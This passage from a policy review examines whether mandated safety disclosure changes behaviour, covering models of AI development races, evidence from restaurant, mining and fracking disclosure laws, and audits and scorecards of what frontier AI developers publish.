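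These models support a truce more clearly than a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. A race to the top requires a reward for being careful. In the two-developer example, a reward above 1 would work as well as a penalty above 1 for rushing. The reward could come from customers, insurers or prospective employees, if they value safety enough to pay for it. But without verification, a rushing developer could collect the reward too, and rushing would again be worth 1 more than being careful.

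### Disclosing capabilities and disclosing safeguards

Information about capabilities can speed up a race by showing developers that a rival is close. Information about safeguards, such as how a developer protects a model from theft or how long it tests before release, can ease the pressure to race by showing rivals that it is still taking the precautions it promised.

Ding models a developer that has proof its model has a dangerous ability. Publishing the proof helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the developer is well advanced. In Ding's main example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Advanced developers have the most to lose from this, so they publish only 18% of such findings, compared with 28% for less advanced developers. Public warnings still reduce the chance of an accident slightly, by 0.024 percentage points. If developers can also warn defenders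 confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large.

Ding also finds that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk if developers receive no outside reward for them. A developer that warns only to avoid an accident will do so only when the defenders' preparations reduce the risk by more than the rival's haste raises it. Rewards weaken this safeguard. In the example, with a large enough reward, the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk of an accident rises. The result can also fail if the rival's haste endangers outsiders whose losses the developer ignores.

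The same figures also show a risk of compulsory publication. If a law made every such finding public, the rival would speed up each time, and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If every finding went confidentially to defenders, the chance would fall by 0.4 points, even though confidential reports protect fewer systems in the example. Both calculations assume that developers keep running the tests. The numbers are invented, but they show why who receives a finding can matter as much as the duty to report it.

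A sensible starting point is to publish safeguards and send the most sensitive capability findings to a regulator or to defenders. Information about safeguards cannot always be separated from information about capabilities. For example, a test showing that a model can help with virology reveals a capability, but it is also the reason for a safeguard. An agreement to limit the speed of development, like those some developers proposed in 2026, requires someone to check capabilities, but an inspector could confirm that each developer had kept to the limit without publishing its progress.

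A laggard's behaviour also depends on how capable it is and how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without an outside enforcer, because each side loses something if it ends.

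### Assumptions and possible tests

The more alarming results assume that a developer can gain speed by giving up safety. Researchers could check this by comparing how long developers test their models when a rival is close and when it is not. They would also need to find out whether shorter testing led to earlier releases, since a shortage of computing power might have set the release date anyway.

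Another assumption is that the race has one prize. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a single developer wins it, so there is no later round in which to punish cheating. Repeated games describe the industry better if developers that fall behind usually recover their customers within months, whereas a lead that lasted and kept growing would fit the one-prize models better.

The models are also unrealistic about who a disaster would harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume it would hurt every competitor equally. A developer would take less care than their model predicts if most of the harm fell on others. Comparing the losses of developers, rivals and the public after serious incidents would show how far the assumption is wrong.

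Whether warnings speed up rivals is easier to investigate. Ding suggests comparing a rival's actions after a warning with the computing and release schedules it had already set, and separating faster capability research from purely defensive measures. Published warnings alone would be a biased sample, so an oversight body would also need confidential records of developers' unpublished findings. The case for visible restraint can also be tested. If it is right, then after a rival abandons restraint, promises that outsiders can verify should survive more often where the rival becomes careful again than where it keeps rushing. Unverified promises should survive equally often in either case.

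## Field studies and experiments on disclosure in other industries

Governments have made restaurants, mines, gas drillers and food makers disclose facts about safety, and researchers have since checked whether these businesses became safer. The best studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares businesses that had to disclose with similar ones that did not, before and after the law took effect. If injuries fall by 15% at the mines a law covers and by 5% at other mines, researchers attribute the difference of 10 percentage points to the law. This is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, which was probably not true in the best-known study of disclosure.

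### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began giving each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers knew little about the results. Many cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others left the choice to the owner, at least for a time.

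Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that hygiene scores rose by 5.3% where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not responded to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A (almost $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

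Restaurant hygiene scores rose by 3.9% even where display was voluntary. The rise is consistent with unravelling, but Jin and Leslie warned against that interpretation because owners may have been preparing for compulsory display.

The rise in scores is weaker evidence than the fall in illness. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie had no group of ungraded restaurants for comparison. A suspicious number of restaurants also scored exactly 90 after grading began, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking violations to spare restaurants a B. The argument that kitchens had really become cleaner therefore relied heavily on the hospital data.

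Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that hospital data could not support the claim that restaurant grading had reduced food-borne illness in Los Angeles. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions varied too much to reveal even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and reports of food-borne illness for 1990 to 2015. In the years before grading began, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single large egg farm. Illness then fell across the region. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not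 grade restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as though other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same apparent effect there. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that illness in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but reported no significant difference from the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak is the better explanation, because illness in those counties began to fall before 1998, and Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none.

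Grades may still reduce illness. In an earlier version of their article, Ho and colleagues explained that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a sound analysis could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

Other research supports the finding that customers react to hygiene scores, especially prominent ones. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting the city's scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning message on the pages of the worst restaurants cut these intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

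Grades can also become less reliable once money depends on them. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had nevertheless followed Los Angeles in adopting grades by 2019. Officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified, so this fall helped to spread the policy even though it was probably a by-product of contaminated eggs.

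### Mine safety and investors

American mines have long had to report safety information to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes it online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat much of this information to investors. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) rule, their regular reports must list safety violations, penalties and deaths. They must also make a separate filing when they receive certain orders, such as one concerning an imminent danger. The law made almost no new information public, so any effect had to come from more people noticing what was already published.

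Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC with mines whose owners did not. According to a summary in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, they found that the filings reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies changed how they operated, giving up some output for safety. Under-reporting could explain some of the fall in reported injuries, but citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by almost as much.

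Investors' reactions were probably the reason. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in its own filing as well as on the agency's website, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The typical share price reaction to a safety citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investment reacted most strongly.

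This is good evidence that the same facts can have more effect when presented to a different audience, but weaker evidence for disclosure on its own, because federal inspectors were already visiting these mines and penalising violations. Much of Glaeser and Guay's (2017) commentary on the study, *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, is about how far its result applies elsewhere. Olsen et al. (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, use the mining rule to argue that governments are unlikely to achieve their aims if they set reporting thresholds without first researching where to set them.

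### Fracking, greenhouse gases and the public

Fracking companies force fluid into rock to release oil and gas. Much of the harm they cause falls on other people, because wastewater can pollute rivers those people use. From about 2010, many American states made these companies disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid. Many observers doubted that this alone would reduce pollution.

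Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of water quality from 2006 to 2019. They compared watersheds that had fracking with nearby watersheds that did not, before and after each state's disclosure law took effect. They found that concentrations of four salts common in fracking wastewater fell by 9% to 14%, though the result for bromide was generally not statistically significant. Another version of the paper, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), gives a range of 9% to 17%.

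Several checks support the result. Salt levels did not fall significantly in areas with only conventional drilling, which the laws did not cover. Other kinds of water pollution, which would have changed if the local economy had slowed, did not show the same decline. The result also held when Bonetti and colleagues accounted for new rules on wastewater and drilling.

They also found a plausible physical cause. Salt levels usually spike between three and six months after drilling starts, when a well brings large amounts of wastewater to the surface. After the disclosure laws, these spikes were 22% smaller, and spills and leaks became less likely. Companies started slightly fewer wells, but each well produced as much as before. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from more careful handling of wastewater.

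The laws worked through local pressure. Soon after they took effect, local newspapers wrote more about the environmental effects of fracking, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved most where this pressure grew most, where a local newspaper or environmental group already existed, and where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells.

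This is the strongest evidence that disclosure can reduce external harm. People who buy gas have little reason to pay extra for clean water in someone else's county, and nobody can easily trace polluted water to one driller, yet drillers took more care. Bonetti and colleagues compare the pressure to a tax on pollution. It increased the share of the harm that drillers had to bear, which disclosure alone might not have changed in the earlier example of the $10 million safeguard. Still, more than three-quarters of the typical spike remained. Some of the pressure may have come from the prospect of stricter rules or a ban, in which case disclosure worked partly because regulation might follow.

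Greenhouse gases do even more of their damage to outsiders. Downar and colleagues (2021) studied a rule that made listed British companies publish their emissions, and found that those companies cut emissions more than comparable European companies did. Bonetti and colleagues point out that such studies give little evidence of why emissions fell. Critics can also attribute emissions to a particular company more easily than they can water pollution.

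### Disclosures that misled or backfired

Government inspectors and water monitors supplied much of the evidence in the restaurant, mining and fracking studies, but food makers write their own nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later gave up random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. The 48% figure is old and concerns two vitamins, but without random checks there is no good way to tell how much labels have improved.

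Competitors sometimes try to police each other's claims. POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola for allegedly misleading customers about the pomegranate in one of its drinks. The US Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016. During the case, the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM for claiming that its juice prevented disease. AI developers could likewise challenge each other's safety claims, but a company that exaggerates its own might be reluctant to.

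Truthful labels can have perverse effects. After American law began requiring labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it. Shen and colleagues explain that a company was less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much sesame than for declaring too little. The news report they cite adds that sesame went into more foods. People with the allergy therefore had fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by warning that all its models might be dangerous, which would not help anyone identify the one that was.

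Some organisations improve their published results by changing which cases they accept. A surgeon, for example, can lower a published death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and co-authors, which concluded that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie similarly warned that health insurers might chase the best grade even if it measured the wrong things.

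Many disclosure policies do little. Ho and colleagues describe research in which ratings led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only to a minimal extent. Jin and Leslie mention an earlier study which found that a free service telling parents about the quality and price of local childcare had no detectable effect on quality. The mining and fracking results are therefore better than average, and are not a reasonable default expectation for a new disclosure law.

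### Experiments with senders, receivers and advisers

Researchers in the field can seldom tell what each person knew and believed, but in an experiment they can control it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a two-player game. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number, earning more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher it is.

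If both players reasoned as the theory assumes, receivers would take silence to mean the number was 1, and senders would reveal any higher number. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers but often hid low ones. Receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent, so senders benefited from hiding low numbers. Receivers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback about the true numbers. People who often buy the same product may get such feedback, but nobody can get it about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

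*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar close up gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Some participants learned that their adviser would profit from a high estimate.

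Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about it. Those people allowed for some exaggeration, but not enough, and their estimates were worse than when they didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

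Compulsory disclosure would fix the problem in the number game, because receivers would see every number, but not the problem with the jars, because people told that an adviser is biased still do not know how biased. A developer's test results are more like the numbers, and a statement that it has a commercial interest in reassuring the public is more like the advisers' disclosure. That difference is a reason to prefer rules that require specific results over rules that require general warnings. However, the players in both experiments were individuals with small sums at stake, and companies with lawyers and reputations may behave differently.

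### Where the reviews disagree

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed 18 transparency policies. Shen and colleagues summarise it as finding that the policies often failed because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. But Fung and his co-authors also thought that well-designed disclosure could work. In their view, users need information they can understand when they make a decision. Those decisions must then give companies a reason to change, and the change must serve the policy's purpose. Their model was Los Angeles restaurant grades.

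Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, were much more pessimistic. They called disclosure a "spectacular failure", mainly because most people cannot understand or use the amount of information they receive. American home loans are an extreme case, with some 50 disclosure forms. Even they at first treated the Los Angeles grades as an example of effective simplification, but by 2014 they doubted the reported fall in illness.

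Researchers disagree about whether better design can make disclosure work, and the re-analysis by Ho and colleagues weakens the optimists' favourite example. The re-analysis does less to weaken the case for disclosure to specialists. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main complaint is that ordinary people have too much to read, but fund managers read the mining reports, and journalists and campaigners used the fracking data. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to AI disclosures aimed at individual users than to reports for investors, researchers or regulators.

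### How well frontier AI fits the successful cases

The successful policies had several features in common, though none of the three best-documented cases had all of them in the same form.

| Feature | Restaurant grades | Mine safety filings | Fracking disclosure | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple measure | A letter in the window | Counts of violations, orders and deaths | No score, but a named operator at a known place | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
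| Facts from outsiders | County inspectors | Federal inspectors | Water monitoring stations | Mostly developers' own tests, with some outside evaluation |
| Repeated events | About two inspections a year | Regular citations and injuries | Thousands of new wells | Many small incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Identifiable victims | Customers | Workers | Local residents | Often unknown in advance |
| An audience with power | Customers | Investors | Newspapers, campaigners and voters | Governments, investors, staff and large customers |
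| An affordable remedy | Cleaner kitchens | Safer work for slightly less output | Better handling of wastewater | Sometimes a safeguard, sometimes only delay |

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a hygiene score. A model may be safe in one respect and dangerous in another, and developers can test the same danger in different ways. A regulator could invent a letter grade, but developers would have a strong reason to aim for the grade, and evaluators might hesitate to give anything below an A. Disclosure can work without a single score, as it did under the fracking laws, which gave local groups simple facts, such as who was drilling where, that they could combine with their own observations. The closest AI equivalents would be plain facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a developer completed a promised test before release.

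A more serious difference is that inspectors decided whether a kitchen was dirty or a mine was unsafe, while an AI developer usually chooses its own tests, runs them and describes the results. In this respect, a system card is more like a nutrition label than a restaurant grade. Requiring outside evaluation, as the Illinois law does, brings AI closer to the cases where disclosure worked, provided the evaluators can choose what to examine.

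The evidence from these industries applies well to AI harms that are frequent and visible. If a chatbot often gives dangerous medical advice, researchers can measure the rate, victims can complain and hospitals can choose another product. Disclosing such failures could plausibly work as restaurant and mining disclosure did. But nobody knows who the victims of a future biological attack will be. In the fracking case, much of the effect came from local knowledge and anger, which are hard to create around a danger that isn't tied to a place.

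Buyers, staff and investors can all put pressure on AI developers. Governments and large companies buy a great deal of AI, and skilled staff can leave. Investors can also punish a developer, but the evidence for this comes mostly from publicly traded companies. The mining rule applied to those companies, and water quality improved most where publicly traded companies owned more of the fracking wells. A developer that raises its money privately has fewer investors, though each may have more influence.

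The most important difference between these industries and AI development may be how much a company loses by responding to disclosure. A mine that loses 0.9% of its productivity can still sell the rest of its output, while an AI developer in a close race could lose far more by pausing for extra tests. Neither the mining study nor the fracking study shows that disclosure can overcome an incentive of that size. Restaurants and drillers also knew how to fix their problems. If a developer discovers a dangerous tendency in a model that nobody knows how to remove, disclosure can create pressure to delay the model, but it won't show the developer how to fix it.

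Rare disasters also make it hard to learn whether a disclosure law is working. Ho and colleagues could not reliably detect a 20% fall in an illness that put several hundred people in Los Angeles hospitals each year. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year and a disclosure law halved it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 90% to 95%. Ten years without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the law had helped.

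Researchers can study warning signs instead, as Bonetti and colleagues did with salts and spills. They could measure whether a law leads developers to test for longer, tighten security or have fewer near misses. These signs are useful only if they are related to catastrophic risk. Restaurant scores rose in Los Angeles, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. The link between everyday AI incidents and an unprecedented disaster is much less certain than the link between dirty kitchens and food poisoning.

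The difficulty is greater because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas Jin and Leslie had 13,544 restaurants in their main sample and Bonetti and colleagues had more than 150,000 wells. The AI companies also sell in the same markets, and most of them face the same laws at about the same time. Researchers may never be able to cleanly compare developers that must disclose with similar ones that need not, so evidence about AI has to come mainly from closely studying what individual companies publish and do.

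## Audits and scorecards of what AI developers publish

Most scorecards of AI developers measure only disclosure, because researchers can do that from public documents. If a developer promises to protect its models from theft, for example, researchers can check whether it describes its security measures. Checking whether the description is true usually requires access to the company, and finding out whether having to publish it led the developer to improve its security requires some idea of what the company would have done otherwise.

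### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, for transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it. Disclosing how much water the final training run used earns the same score as testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results.

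The team asked 23 developers to report on themselves. Seven agreed, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has been reversed, but the three averages are hard to compare. In 2025, nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team revised the other 36, often making them stricter. In 2024, companies could for the first time submit information they had never published, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of that year's rise.

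The companies changed too. Four of the 13 scored in 2025 were new, and they averaged only 21.5. The published scores of companies that stayed in the index show a smaller fall:

| Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |
| The seven of those that reported on themselves both times | – | 56 | 54 |
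| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 38 | 50 | 38 |

Most of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the choice of companies and from who wrote the reports. The decline among the five large developers in the last row is more worrying. Stricter indicators could explain some of it, but not every case. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and no longer described which behaviours it had trained the model to avoid. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

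The same five developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, while IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. (One passage in the paper gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta, but these do not fit the published average.) Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

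Five companies are too few to test this explanation, and there is a simpler one. Large developers say little about training data and computing power, where disclosure could help rivals or people suing for copyright infringement, but they have the staff to write detailed policies on how customers may use their models. They would lose points for the first and gain them for the second, which would also put them in the middle.

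The type of customer also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them. This fits the economic theory that firms disclose what buyers will pay to know. It gives no reason to expect firms to disclose dangers to people who aren't their customers.

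The total score is also a poor guide to safety disclosure. IBM came first with a model that cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, but earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% of those for disclosing safeguards built into the model. Google earned 20% and 40%, and xAI earned no points in either category.

AI companies publish more about what their models can do than about the harm the models might cause. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while disclosing its risks frankly could help someone sue.

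The index may lead companies to disclose more. Wan and colleagues credit it with some of the new information companies published about preventing model theft, and see the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that it improves companies' incentives. But it awards points for publishing information without checking whether it is true. A developer could also gain points by describing weak security in detail.

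### The White House and Seoul pledges

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. They searched material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of meeting them. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

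The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Elsewhere the paper gives this average as 23%, apparently because one table gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.

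A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep its commitment and still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores are equally uninformative. The best result, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several companies earned those points because they made no models that produce either.

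The pledge's vague wording caused further problems. Companies promised to "protect children", for example, without saying what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues gave credit for positive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta therefore received the point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

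Wang and colleagues also compared some companies' claims with the companies' own documents. Salesforce said that its rewards for people who report security flaws helped to meet the pledge, but did not say whether they covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public model documentation as sharing information with governments and other companies. The researchers rejected both claims. This method can catch a claim that does not match a company's documents, but it cannot detect false information in the documents themselves.

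The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies do. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September, but Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' existing practices probably fitted the pledge better. Without scores from before the pledge, nobody can separate its effects from what companies were already doing. The researchers recommend that future pledges set precise goals and require companies to report what they changed.

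At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published since the summit, using 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people.

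The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored 52%. Almost none set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would make the company pause development. The low scores show that a company can publish a framework while committing itself to little. They do not prove that any company broke its promise, because the scoring criteria are stricter than the Seoul text.

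The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published framework in June 2026. It also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Twice a year it asks outside experts to grade leading developers, hoping that public comparison will pressure them to improve. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey.

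No company earned an overall grade above C+. Companies generally did best on sharing information and worst on "existential safety", which concerns their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival:

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
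| Z.ai | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F |

The gap between the last two columns is evidence that openness and safety are different things. The reviewers thought that even the companies most willing to explain themselves had poor plans for the most serious risks. However, they may have been too harsh on companies that publish little, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a company has a good plan it keeps secret or no plan at all.

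These grades depend more on judgement than the scores for transparency or the White House pledge do. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. Several reviewers are also prominent advocates of stronger AI safety measures. A different panel might have graded differently, though that does not make these grades wrong.

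Seven of the eight companies that also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) scored lower in July. Anthropic's score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 on a scale where a C is worth 2, while xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The institute had added two indicators in the meantime, so the small changes mean little. The larger ones might reflect real changes at the companies, but the grades alone cannot show whether public comparison caused any of them.

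### California's law on training data

Companies can ignore a scorecard or a voluntary pledge, but in theory they cannot ignore a law. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level". An earlier draft required "a description" of the data, and Shen and colleagues trace the change to industry objections about trade secrets and feasibility. Legislators also allowed developers to give a general range for the amount of data they used.

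Shen and colleagues looked at how four companies responded. OpenAI said in a short document that it used public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and said that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item the law lists.

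xAI sued to block the law. It argued that the law would unconstitutionally force it to speak and to give away trade secrets, and that competitors would benefit more than consumers. The other three companies' statements make this fear look exaggerated, since a rival could learn very little from OpenAI's or Google's.

Three of the four companies published statements, but Shen and colleagues judge none of them specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers use data. Shen and colleagues could not check the statements against the training data. Four prominent companies are too few to estimate how many developers comply.

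### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 gives a better idea of how many companies comply with an AI disclosure law. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an annual independent audit for racial and sex bias and publish a summary. They must also tell applicants that they use one.

The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on disclosure and sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

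In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that posts nothing might have no such tool, might have concluded that the law does not cover the tool it has, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. The same uncertainty protected the silent developers in the earlier example, because buyers could not tell those with bad test results from those that had not tested.

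Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools are fair, but employers with worse results might also have decided that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The city's rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that they do not settle how auditors should get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out some historical data if they disclose that choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that the law's tests raise problems with the groups they cover and the reliability of the data. Both work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have practical experience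 of the law and a commercial interest in more thorough audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They were better than the students at identifying likely breaches, which suggests that an active regulator could overcome some of the uncertainty.

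Job applicants who have seen no notice may not know that an algorithm rejected them, so they are badly placed to complain. The public could similarly be unaware of a dangerous test result if a frontier AI developer did not report it. Enforcement that relies on complaints will miss such cases unless employees come forward.

### An experiment with model cards

Scorecards record what companies chose to publish, so they cannot easily show the effects of publishing. In *What's documented in AI?*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to study those effects by adding model documentation themselves. They first analysed 32,111 existing model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually described how they had trained their models but were much less likely to fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

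Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They found a moderate association between adding a card and an increase in weekly downloads.

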